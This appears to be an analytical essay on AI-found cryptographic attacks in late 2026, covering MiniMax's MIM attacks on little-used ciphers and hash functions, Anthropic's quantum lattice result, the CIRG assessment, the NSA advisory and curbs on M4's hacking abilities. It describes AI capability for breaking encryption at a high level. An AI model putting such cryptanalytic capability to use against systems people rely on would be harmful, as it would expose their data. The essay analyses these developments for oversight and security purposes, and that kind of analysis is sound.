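The speed comparison changed the most. On 26 November the business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道) reported in *MiniMax攻破密码难题* (2026) that unnamed outsiders were praising MIM as "40,000 times faster than Claude". The figure refers to the McEliece challenge, and the accounts differ on what MIM's program was faster than.

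| Source | Speed-up | Faster than what |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Hundreds to tens of thousands of times | "Prior state-of-the-art solvers" |
| 网易智能 | Hundreds to tens of thousands of times | The best existing algorithms |
| TechNode | Up to 43,400 times | Existing implementations |
| 高 | 43,400 times | The best record published at a leading cryptography conference |
| Faisal | Up to 43,400 times | Anthropic's cluster of graphics processors |
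| 21世纪经济报道 | 6,180 to 43,400 times | Anthropic's cluster of graphics processors |

The phrase about Claude is wrong whichever of these is correct. The ratio compares two finished programs, not two AI models. Even if Claude had written the slower program, the ratio would show only that MIM's program was faster.

The newspaper's range clears up part of the confusion over the numbers. The older record of 9.2 hours is about 6,180 times MIM's slowest time of 5.36 seconds, so that record seems to correspond to the smallest speed-up in the range. The figure of 43,400 presumably comes from another instance, on which the older program took at least 21 hours.

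The newspaper's report also makes Anthropic's involvement look more likely than Faisal's article alone would. Its figures are more precise than his, so its reporter probably did not copy them from him, and both may have taken the reference to Anthropic from MiniMax's own material. 高 could still be right about the conference if the record came from a paper whose authors had used Anthropic's machines. TechNode's vaguer wording was the safest choice.

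### Named and unnamed experts

高 reports that Henry Yuen, a professor of quantum cryptography at Columbia University, cited MiniMax's results in a recent lecture as an example of frontier research. The article includes a picture from the lecture and a link to a point about nine minutes into a recording, but 高 does not report what Yuen said about the attacks or whether he had examined any of them. Speakers often mention recent results to show where a field is heading, and they seldom check them first. Quantum cryptography is also quite different from finding collisions in a hash function or forging messages for COLM.

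The other named researcher is Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof. Faisal writes only that Alpöge "publicly noted the results", and 高 says more generally that members of Anthropic's team reposted them. An employee of a competitor has no obvious reason to advertise MiniMax's work, so this suggests Alpöge found it interesting. But noting the results is not a technical endorsement, and Alpöge, who had just published the proof, would have had little time to read eight reports on cryptanalysis.

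The Leiphone article quotes Matthew Green, a well-known cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, but his remark concerns Anthropic's results from July. Readers could easily mistake it for praise of MIM.

Its unnamed experts are more relevant. The veteran of the Beijing Olympics security team listed the tests a sound result must pass, ending with a check by a third party. 高 does not report whether this expert thought MiniMax's results had passed them. The cryptographer who thought it too early to call ARADI completely broken did not have the designers' criteria for its parameters, which would show which attacks the designers had considered and how many rounds they expected each to reach. Without those criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether MIM's eight-round attack surprised the NSA or fell within the margin the agency had planned for.

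高 follows this caution with a much bolder claim, that the test exposed a fundamental mathematical defect in ARADI and would force its designers to build something safer. MIM did find a regularity that nobody had noticed. But cryptanalysts have attacked shortened versions of almost every serious cipher, including AES, and nobody concludes that the designers must start again.

The experts in the Business Herald, also anonymous, noted that the published results do not include an actual break of any mainstream scheme. They called on leading AI companies to disclose whether they have tried their strongest models on systems already in use, and what happened. MiniMax's reassurance does not include this information.

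The demand is sensible but hard to meet. A company that found nothing could say so at once, giving its customers some reason to feel safer, but one that found a serious weakness would have to stay quiet until somebody had fixed it. If companies spoke up only when they had found nothing, people could infer from a company's silence that it had found a weakness. A regular report, published after a fixed delay and covering failures as well as successes, would avoid this problem.

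21世纪经济报道 returned to the subject on 30 November with *AI冲击密码学，链上资产安全吗？* (2026), which connects AI cryptanalysis to quantum computers. Attackers can already record encrypted traffic and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The article argues that AI could shorten the wait, because a mathematical attack found by a model might not need a quantum computer.

The reasoning is correct, and it applies to any new attack that runs on ordinary machines, whoever finds it. MiniMax's results do little to bring that day closer, since none of the schemes that MIM broke is known to carry traffic worth recording. The results also don't bear directly on the question in the title, whether assets held on blockchains are safe. Bitcoin, for example, relies on SHA-256 and elliptic-curve signatures, and neither is among MIM's published targets.

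### Designers, challenge organisers and outside runs

TechNode, Faisal and the Sunday evening items don't quote any designer of COLM, SBC-VOLE, ROLLO or ARADI, or anyone from the institute that set the McEliece challenge. The lack of quotes is weak evidence of what these people thought, because cryptographers usually answer an attack on one of NIST's mailing lists, on their scheme's website or in a paper on the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. A reporter writing three paragraphs on a Monday morning is unlikely to check these, and some answers take weeks to write.

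In July, by contrast, HAWK's designers responded publicly within a day. Green published his analysis in Cryptography Engineering just as quickly, because people online had been asking him what Anthropic's attacks meant. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard, so the agency and everyone planning to use the scheme needed an answer quickly. No comparable decision depended on MiniMax's results.

Nobody outside MiniMax appears to have reported running its code since Faisal's remark about reproduction. Several of the attacks finish within seconds on a single core, so computing time cannot be the reason. The code has been public since 20 November, and somebody outside the company has very probably tried at least one of the programs.

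The lack of public complaints is mild evidence that the programs work. People who found that they worked would have had little to write about, while a failure would have been far more interesting, especially as MiniMax is a listed company that had publicly claimed its scripts leave "zero room for hallucination". The evidence would be stronger if more specialists had shown signs of examining the programs.

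### Why specialists may have said little

MiniMax had the bad luck to upload its work on the day of the Riemann proof, which settled a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Business Herald also notes that OpenAI had recently published, all at once, several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. 高 treats the coincidence with the Riemann proof as adding to the importance of MiniMax's release, but it probably meant that fewer people read it. MiniMax then made its main announcement on a Sunday evening, in Chinese.

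Competition for attention explains the lack of press coverage better than the lack of expert response, because few of the people who can judge a forgery against COLM also check proofs in number theory. The age of the targets probably mattered more to cryptographers. Verifying the Waterfall attack would have confirmed that a function its own submitter gave up on in 2008 or 2009 is insecure.

McEliece specialists were more concerned with the doubts about full-size keys that Ivezic had reported in October. Solving 55 more puzzles at much smaller sizes did not change those doubts.

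AI-found attacks were also no longer a novelty, although Faisal wrote that cryptographers had thought such a thing "still years away". Anthropic had reported results in July, and in August *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reported that eight published constructions fail to deliver what their authors promise. One is an electronic voting protocol that fails to let voters under pressure hide how they voted. Another is a hash function for signatures that gives two readable messages of equal length the same output.

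Olejnik and Naskrecki's AI agents generate many ideas for attacks, most of them wrong, and exact tests eliminate the failures before a researcher judges the rest. Their paper also describes three targets on which the agents found no attack, while MiniMax left out this kind of information. Anyone who had read the paper would have found MIM's results less startling, though MIM's attacks cover a wider range of designs.

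Careful responses also take time, as Anthropic's researchers had found with the AES attack, and only ten days passed between MiniMax's upload and the end of November. Running a program is quick, but working out how each attack relates to earlier ones and whether the idea behind it is new takes longer.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, was worried about this kind of work in the summer. The article from Leiden University describes the constant maintenance that mathematics needs to stay usable, including classifying and comparing results. AI can learn from papers and now produces new knowledge, but Ducas thinks it has not learned to do that maintenance diligently. Researchers get little credit for doing it for an abandoned hash function.

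COLM and SBC-VOLE have designers with reputations to defend, so those two results are the most likely to draw a detailed technical reply. A reply to either would be more useful than all of the press coverage in November.

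## Late November and early December: Anthropic's lattice findings and MiniMax's limits on M4

When MiniMax published its attack code on 20 November, hardly anyone was using the designs it broke. On 16 November, Anthropic had privately sent several cryptographers results about lattices, which are the basis of the post-quantum standards that companies and governments are now installing. A new group that includes those cryptographers published an assessment on 30 November. MiniMax became more cautious around 4 December, when it launched its M4 model with weakened hacking abilities and withheld the weights.

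### A quantum attack on structured lattices

NIST's two main lattice standards are ML-KEM, the finished version of Kyber, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, the finished version of Dilithium, for signatures. Both hide a secret in a long list of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations if not for the errors, which force an attacker to search a lattice in hundreds of dimensions.

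Writing out such a lattice in full takes a lot of space, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates a much longer one by a fixed rule. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 bytes for FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the structure. An attacker may also be able to exploit the structure, as Claude Mythos Preview did with HAWK's extra symmetry in July.

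Anthropic's researchers, working with AI, have now found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure more generally. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) describes it as "quasi-polynomial" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which here means that the work grows roughly like *n* raised to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block. Cryptographers had believed that the work grows exponentially with *n*, which is far faster.

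The table shows the difference with simple formulas chosen for illustration. Neither column is the cost of a real attack.

| Block size *n* | Exponential, 2^(*n*/2) | Quasi-polynomial, *n*^(log₂ *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^256 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^100 |

The actual attack starts from a much higher operation count. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the key-exchange standard, uses blocks of 256 numbers, and its designers meant it to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against it, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The group calls this scale "galactic", computer scientists' joking term for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

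If the quasi-polynomial attack took exactly 2^1000 operations at *n* = 256 and grew at the quasi-polynomial rate from there, it would fall below the exponential column only when *n* reached about 4,600. Both attacks would then need around 2^2,300 operations. At today's sizes the older attacks are much faster, though still far too slow to be practical.

Another reason the finding doesn't transfer directly to the standards is that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks, not by making each block larger. ML-KEM's three versions use two, three and four blocks, all with *n* = 256. In CIRG's formula for the running time, the number of blocks increases the exponent, so the attack gets drastically slower at each higher level. The weakness appears if someone scales the schemes up by enlarging the blocks, an approach NIST did not choose.

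The result still matters. If the computation needed to attack structured lattices can grow this slowly in one direction, cryptographers can no longer assume that the structure is harmless. CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is unclear whether these improvements will reduce the computation needed at the sizes people use or only improve the formula for enormous ones.

Some of Anthropic's results were reassuring. The company found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG treats these results as meaningful evidence that schemes such as FrodoKEM would resist a quantum computer. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked for attacks, which CIRG doesn't say in its assessment.

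A separate line of attack runs on ordinary computers. OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles, and researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time. CIRG mentions this only to distinguish it from Anthropic's result, and does not estimate how much computation it would take against ML-KEM.

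### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG's 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Most are university researchers, including Dan Boneh at Stanford, Nadia Heninger at UC San Diego, and Matthew Green, who had written about Anthropic's attacks in July. The group advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected, and prepare systems for the next one.

Several of the group's members are leading experts on structured lattices. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both Kyber and Dilithium. In 2010, he, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan and a third researcher introduced Ring-LWE, one of the main structured lattice problems. The group's recommendation that NIST standardize alternatives is more persuasive because Lyubashevsky and Peikert might be expected to defend Ring-LWE.

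The group became public amid a weekend of speculation about AI breakthroughs, described by Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. One rumour was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The speculation prompted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to tell customers on 28 November that it knew of no specific, immediate threat. Steve Weis, a co-author of Anthropic's HAWK paper, then drew attention to CIRG's website, where a statement was marked "Forthcoming".

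Weis clarified on 29 November that CIRG is independent of Anthropic and that the post was not meant as a hint. The group had not yet said whether its formation was related to AI. The assessment appeared the next day. Its opening paragraph makes the connection fairly clear, since several members had been reading Anthropic's results for two weeks, but it does not give the date of or reason for their decision to form a group.

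Otto also noted that the website does not explain how CIRG will choose what to review, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. These are fair questions, because a company could in future pick reviewers it likes and is not obliged to wait for their answer. But the arrangement worked well in this first case, because the public got the result together with an estimate of its practical cost by people outside the company that found it.

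### What CIRG recommends

CIRG's main advice is to keep replacing older public-key schemes with post-quantum ones. A large quantum computer could break RSA with billions of basic operations, while the new attack on ML-KEM needs more than 2^1000. Anyone who postponed the change because of Anthropic's result would be keeping the much weaker scheme.

The group adds several precautions:

- Organizations that adopt the current standards should use the highest security level their application can support.
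- They should consider hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematical problems so that an attacker has to break all of them.
- They should build systems in which one scheme can be replaced quickly by another.
- NIST and similar bodies should give priority to standardizing more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if these are less efficient.

To follow the last recommendation, NIST would have to reverse a preference, because efficiency was the main attraction of structured lattices and of HAWK. FrodoKEM's keys are twelve times larger than ML-KEM's, which is inconvenient for a web server and may be unworkable for a small device. But Classic McEliece, the older alternative to lattices for key exchange, also had problems by October, so there are few well-studied replacements.

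CIRG also asked AI laboratories to work with cryptographers and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, along with the effort spent on each system. MiniMax's announcement gives neither the failures nor the effort. Anthropic's statement that it found no better attack on unstructured lattices is a start, but it omits the hours and cost, so readers can't tell how serious the attempt was.

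### The NSA's call on 2 December

Two days after CIRG's assessment, the NSA told the operators and suppliers of America's most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate the transition to post-quantum cryptography". Its press release, NSA (2026), cites the familiar threat from quantum computers and also discoveries, reported to the government by "frontier SI companies", that affect some cryptographic systems in use. The agency now writes SI, for superintelligence, where most people write AI. The release also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

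These discoveries are separate from the lattice results, although the dates make them easy to confuse. Castro (2026) distinguishes between them in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their researchers independently found weaknesses in existing systems using unreleased models, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The lattice attack concerns the systems that people are adopting, while the undisclosed weaknesses seem to concern the older ones being replaced. There is no sign that MiniMax's attacks contributed to these discoveries.

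The NSA does not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Those two methods cover most public-key encryption on the internet. Cloudflare and seven other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, issued a joint statement urging organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

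Officials were calmer about the immediate danger. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed a discovery and saw no immediate threat. The urgency and the reassurance are compatible if the attacks are likely to improve but are still too expensive or too narrow to use widely, which outsiders cannot check.

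The NSA's instructions are mostly about preparation:

- Operators should list every place where their systems depend on public-key encryption or signatures.
- They should deal early with firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, because nobody may be able to change how the device checks its signatures after purchase.
- They should write the agency's approved set of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, into their contracts.
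- They should plan to replace equipment that they cannot update.
- They should leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

Much of this was due anyway under a CNSA 2.0 deadline of 1 January, which Otto (2026) points to in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA's advice also fits well with CIRG's. CNSA 2.0 already requires the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and both bodies want systems that can change algorithms easily. They have differed on hybrids, which the NSA has not previously required because it trusts the new algorithms on their own.

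The secrecy is easier to justify here than it would have been for the old hash functions MiniMax attacked, because people rely on the systems concerned. But keeping the details secret for the usual 90 days would achieve little, because replacing public-key encryption across a government takes years and no single manufacturer can issue a fix. Until the details are published, organizations must decide what to replace first without knowing what is wrong.

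The government may go further. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, relays reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for some cryptography research, limit how customers of commercial AI can search for weaknesses, and give the agency early access to important findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused some research at the NSA's request.

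Castro opposes such rules and cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. The government would have held a copy of the keys, but the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the safeguards, and the government dropped the plan. The example is a good argument for letting outsiders examine government designs, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to publish an attack on something that a billion people use.

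A more practical objection is that American rules would not stop a company in Shanghai from running its own model on the same schemes and putting the results on GitHub, as MiniMax's release shows. The rules could also prevent American laboratories from giving CIRG the record of failed attempts it has asked for. Giving the NSA early access would do less harm than the other two ideas, as long as it came with a deadline for telling the designers and the public too.

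### MiniMax restricts M4

MiniMax launched M4 around 4 December. The launch post describes a 2.74-trillion-parameter model that handles text and images and can work with a million tokens at once. The company used the equivalent of 20% of the initial training computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It also trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them.

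The Russian security site SecurityLab reports that MiniMax limited some of M4's hacking abilities before release because of what the model could do in testing. CoinLab, citing the German magazine Dr. Web, reports that MiniMax weakened the public version's attack abilities and will give a full "cyber edition" only to research institutions it has vetted.

The delay in releasing the weights is the more important restriction. While M4 runs only on MiniMax's computers, the company can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. It loses these controls once people download the weights, and they can then try to train the missing abilities back in. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a South China Morning Post report of 7 December, MiniMax's head of AI safety linked the delay to concerns about breaking encryption. MiniMax's November assurance about AES, RSA and SHA-256 covered only the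 attacks it had published, so it is consistent with those concerns.

The delay also makes things harder for universities and small companies, which use open-weight models partly because they can run them privately and cheaply. Designers who want to test a new cipher are among those who now have to apply for access. AIAIAI.FYI's account of the head of safety's comments includes neither a release date for the weights nor a description of what would have to change first.

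### Whether MIM is a version of M4

MiniMax called MIM its "latest Internal Model" and launched M4 two weeks later, so the two might well be the same model. The best evidence is that, according to AIAIAI.FYI, MiniMax's head of safety said "an M4 model" had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, which matches what the company had said about MIM in November.

The launch post gives some indirect support for this. MiniMax calls M4 "the most intelligent model we have ever trained", which would be untrue, at least in a broad sense, if MIM were a separate and stronger system. A model of that size also takes months to train, so M4 must have existed in some form when MIM was producing its attacks.

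CoinLab, however, treats M4 and MIM as separate models with different rules. Institutions can apply for M4's cyber edition, while requests to use MIM are handled separately. This doesn't prove that the models are different, since MIM could be an unfinished version of M4 under its own name. It could also have been one of the 28 specialists that went into M4, or a copy of M4 with extra training in mathematics.

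MIM was most likely an early or unrestricted version of M4, but the evidence is a summary of a newspaper report and some suggestive timing. The public M4 may not be able to repeat MIM's attacks, because MiniMax weakened it and may have changed it in other ways. If the two models are closely related, MiniMax was taking largely the same precaution when it delayed releasing M4's weights and kept MIM private.

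### Moonshot's filter and the draft export controls

MiniMax's Chinese competitor Moonshot had already announced, on 24 October, that it had reduced the hacking abilities of a new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

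The filter moderately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of this ability, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filter. It therefore failed twice as often, but it still outscored the model it replaced. Moonshot nevertheless planned to publish the weights by 4 November, whereas MiniMax weakened its model and also delayed the weights.

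A filter of this kind would probably work less well against cryptanalysis than against hacking. Breaking into a company's server depends on knowing about software flaws, and a developer can try to remove that knowledge from a model. MIM's attack on LOCKER and ROLLO depended on algebra and efficient programming, which customers want a model to be good at. This may be why MiniMax also delayed releasing the weights, though that only postpones the problem.

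In mid-October the Chinese government published draft export controls of its own, which would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict the export of AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Under China's existing rules on technology exports, "restricted" usually means that a company needs a licence. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot made its announcement.

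An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). This suggests the government did not intend to stop MiniMax from selling ordinary access to its models abroad. It is less clear what the draft would mean for a model that finds attacks.

The ban on malware technology would hardly apply to MIM's published work, since a program that produces two colliding Waterfall messages does not infect computers. The restriction on vulnerability discovery comes closer to applying, because MiniMax's definition of vulnerability research covers MIM's search for bugs in reference code, though it would not cover MIM's attacks on COLM and ARADI.

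Officials might not accept such a neat division. The draft cites the danger that AI could help people bypass security protections as one of its reasons, and breaking a cipher in use would do that. But the controls seem to be aimed at tools, so they would more naturally cover MIM's weights, or a copy of M4's cyber edition for a foreign university, than a technical report. Attack programs fall between the two, and a public upload could count as an export because foreigners can download it.

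As reported, the draft could plausibly restrict MiniMax's sharing of MIM abroad, but it is unclear whether it would have stopped the November release. It would not prevent the company from doing the same research inside China. Officials could remove much of the doubt by stating in the final version whether "vulnerability" includes a flaw in a cryptographic design.

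## How the release compares with other AI research results of 2026

By the time MiniMax published, AI models had begun to settle some of the best-known open questions in mathematics. 高 ranks MIM among these results, and MiniMax calls cryptanalysis "a clean testbed" for scientific discovery by language models. The comparison depends on how hard people had already worked on each question, how the answer was checked, what people contributed and spent, and what the company made public.

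### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof on 20 November. Hardly anyone expected one so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

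Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. To trust a Lean proof, people must confirm that it proves the right theorem and that every step is valid. The first part was easy because Lean's mathematical library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in about a day, dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools matched the theorem to that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

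Understanding the proof will take longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with AI help, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Colleagues of Alpöge used Claude to shorten the Lean version to about 76,000 lines within five days, which is still far more than most mathematicians will read.

Alpöge's own contribution was substantial. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of choosing which two ideas to combine and steering towards the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His six-week timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Claude had failed at the problem earlier in the year, although Anthropic says that the attempt produced a smaller new result.

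### Navier–Stokes and the argument over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. The question was one of seven with a $1 million Millennium Prize. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered yes, with a written proof and a Lean version.

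According to OpenAI, as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It then set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important problems. Its agents had a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents were used and that OpenAI estimates the computing cost millions of dollars.

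Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

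Even a vague rumour can help a company, which learns from it that a problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came first. The same question applies to MIM's McEliece keys, since human researchers had published fast methods for those puzzles between March and August.

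The September theorem was also narrower than many people wanted. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result that does not use the force. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026) that they were not learning much from OpenAI's solution.

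### Invariant subspaces and optimization

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of a certain standard kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, giving an example of a transformation that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

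Specialists had been trying to solve the problem for decades, and some expected the opposite answer. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had solved a related version many years earlier, posted a paper arguing that such a subspace always exists. The counterexample is short enough for specialists to read in full.

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One is about linear programming, the standard method for finding, for example, the cheapest delivery schedule that meets a list of constraints. Fast algorithms already existed, but the number of steps they needed could grow with the number of digits in the data, whereas the number the new algorithm needs does not. Stephen Smale included the question of whether such an algorithm exists in his well-known 1998 list of problems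 for the next century.

The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints in a linear program describe a many-sided shape in a high-dimensional space, and the conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners. The Lean checker accepted the disproof.

### The RSA factoring records

RSA's security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress with a public set of challenge numbers, some of which date from 1991. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the US company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis, co-author of Anthropic's HAWK paper, factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

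In both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Factoring an 896-bit number takes six or seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, according to the standard formula for the best published method. That is a respectable gain from engineering and spare hardware, without any new mathematics. By the same formula, the 2048-bit keys in common use are tens of billions of times harder to factor than the 896-bit number, but 1024-bit keys are only about 30 times harder. Weis warned that many organizations with large numbers of data-centre processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

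| Result | Earlier human effort | How people can check it | People's part and known costs | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Since 1859, by generations of mathematicians | Several Lean checkers | Alpöge guided the approach for about six weeks | Lean proof |
| Navier–Stokes | About 90 years | Written proof and Lean | OpenAI chose the problems; computing cost millions of dollars | Written proof and Lean version |
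| Invariant subspaces | Decades | Five pages to read; proof checkers | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument | Short paper |
| Linear programming and Hirsch | Decades | Lean for the Hirsch result | OpenAI released them as AI solutions | Both solutions |
| RSA records | Public challenge since 1991 | Multiply the factors | Lu and Weis directed coding agents on idle machines | The factors |
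| MIM's attacks | From a few months of review to several years of competition | Run the programs | Staff organized and verified the findings | Eight reports and code |

### Where MIM's attacks stand

MIM's targets had received much less attention than any of the mathematical problems. Thousands of mathematicians have known about the Riemann hypothesis since they were students, and many of the best have tried to prove it. If an AI system solves a problem that so many have failed to solve, it has almost certainly done something they could not easily do, whereas a collision in Waterfall may only mean that nobody had looked for one.

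高 describes the mathematical problem behind the McEliece challenge as almost half a century old, but that is the age of the encryption scheme. Solving TII's small puzzles doesn't solve the underlying problem, just as factoring an 896-bit number doesn't make factoring easy.

The RSA records are the best comparison for this part of MIM's work. MIM probably did more mathematics than the RSA agents, since its speed-up did not come from programming alone. But the RSA records matter more in practice, because some old equipment still relies on 1024-bit keys, while TII's puzzles are not used to protect anything.

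The COLM forgery more closely resembles the mathematical results. If it works against the specified design, it casts doubt on the designers' security proof, much as the invariant subspace paper overturned an expectation with a single example, though far fewer people had studied COLM.

MIM's attacks are much quicker to confirm than the theorems. Anyone can run the Waterfall attack in less than a second, whereas one of Rubinstein's checks on the shortened Riemann proof took five hours.

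However, a cryptographic attack can target the wrong problem, just as a formal proof can prove the wrong theorem. The Lean community could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement that experts had vetted in advance. For COLM, someone still has to confirm that the attacked program follows the specification. The problem hardly arises for the TII and RSA challenges, because their organizers published the exact numbers to be solved.

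MIM's cost is unknown, but The Decoder reported that each of Anthropic's July attacks cost about $100,000, far less than the millions OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. Breaking several neglected designs cheaply could matter more to working cryptographers than spending heavily to break a single famous one.

### Breadth as evidence of ability

There is a good argument for ranking MIM's release higher. One theorem, however famous, may owe a lot to a lucky idea, a problem that happens to suit the model, or the person guiding it. Alpöge is an exceptional number theorist, and the same model might have achieved much less with somebody else. MIM attacked hash functions, error-correcting codes, a block cipher and a signature scheme, which require quite different mathematics. A model that can do this is likely to break other designs too.

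高 makes a similar point, crediting Anthropic with the first step and MiniMax with wider coverage. Someone who has just designed a cipher would also learn more from a broad set of attacks than from the Riemann proof. The proof shows that AI can do extraordinary mathematics, but it is little help in predicting how an ordinary new cipher would fare if a company attacked it for a weekend.

The breadth of MiniMax's release sets it apart from a single theorem, but less so from the year's other results taken together. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop". OpenAI and Anthropic also produced the optimization results, the stronger Navier–Stokes theorem, the Riemann proof and the invariant subspace counterexample in less than two weeks. Luck or a suitable problem could explain one of these results,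 but probably not all of them. In cryptanalysis, five models had already shown breadth in July on a benchmark that also counted their failures.

MiniMax's selection of results is another difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, on why the Riemann proof differed from earlier AI successes. One could reasonably ask whether those earlier successes were famous problems that turned out to be easy for AI. That explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis poorly, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign.

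MiniMax chose its examples after it knew which attacks had worked. OpenAI was more informative in September, when it announced a solution to one Millennium problem and said that its agents had tried every open one. Selection is less of a concern with the 94 TII keys because they come from a fixed public list, but they all belong to the same family of puzzles.

MIM's results are also weak evidence about how AI performs in research outside mathematics and programming. Williams suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend much further, and imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Cryptanalysis combines mathematics with programming, so success there cannot show whether the ability extends to other fields. A biologist cannot find out whether a drug works by running a script for a few seconds, but MiniMax's phrase "scientific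 discovery" covers that kind of work as well as cryptanalysis.

The results fit better with a narrower prediction Yudkowsky made after the Riemann proof, that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". MIM is useful evidence for this because it comes from a different company and a different field. It ranks with Anthropic's July attacks as strong applied research, some way below the autumn's theorems. Its broad coverage partly makes up for the weakness of its targets, but not for the unreported failures.

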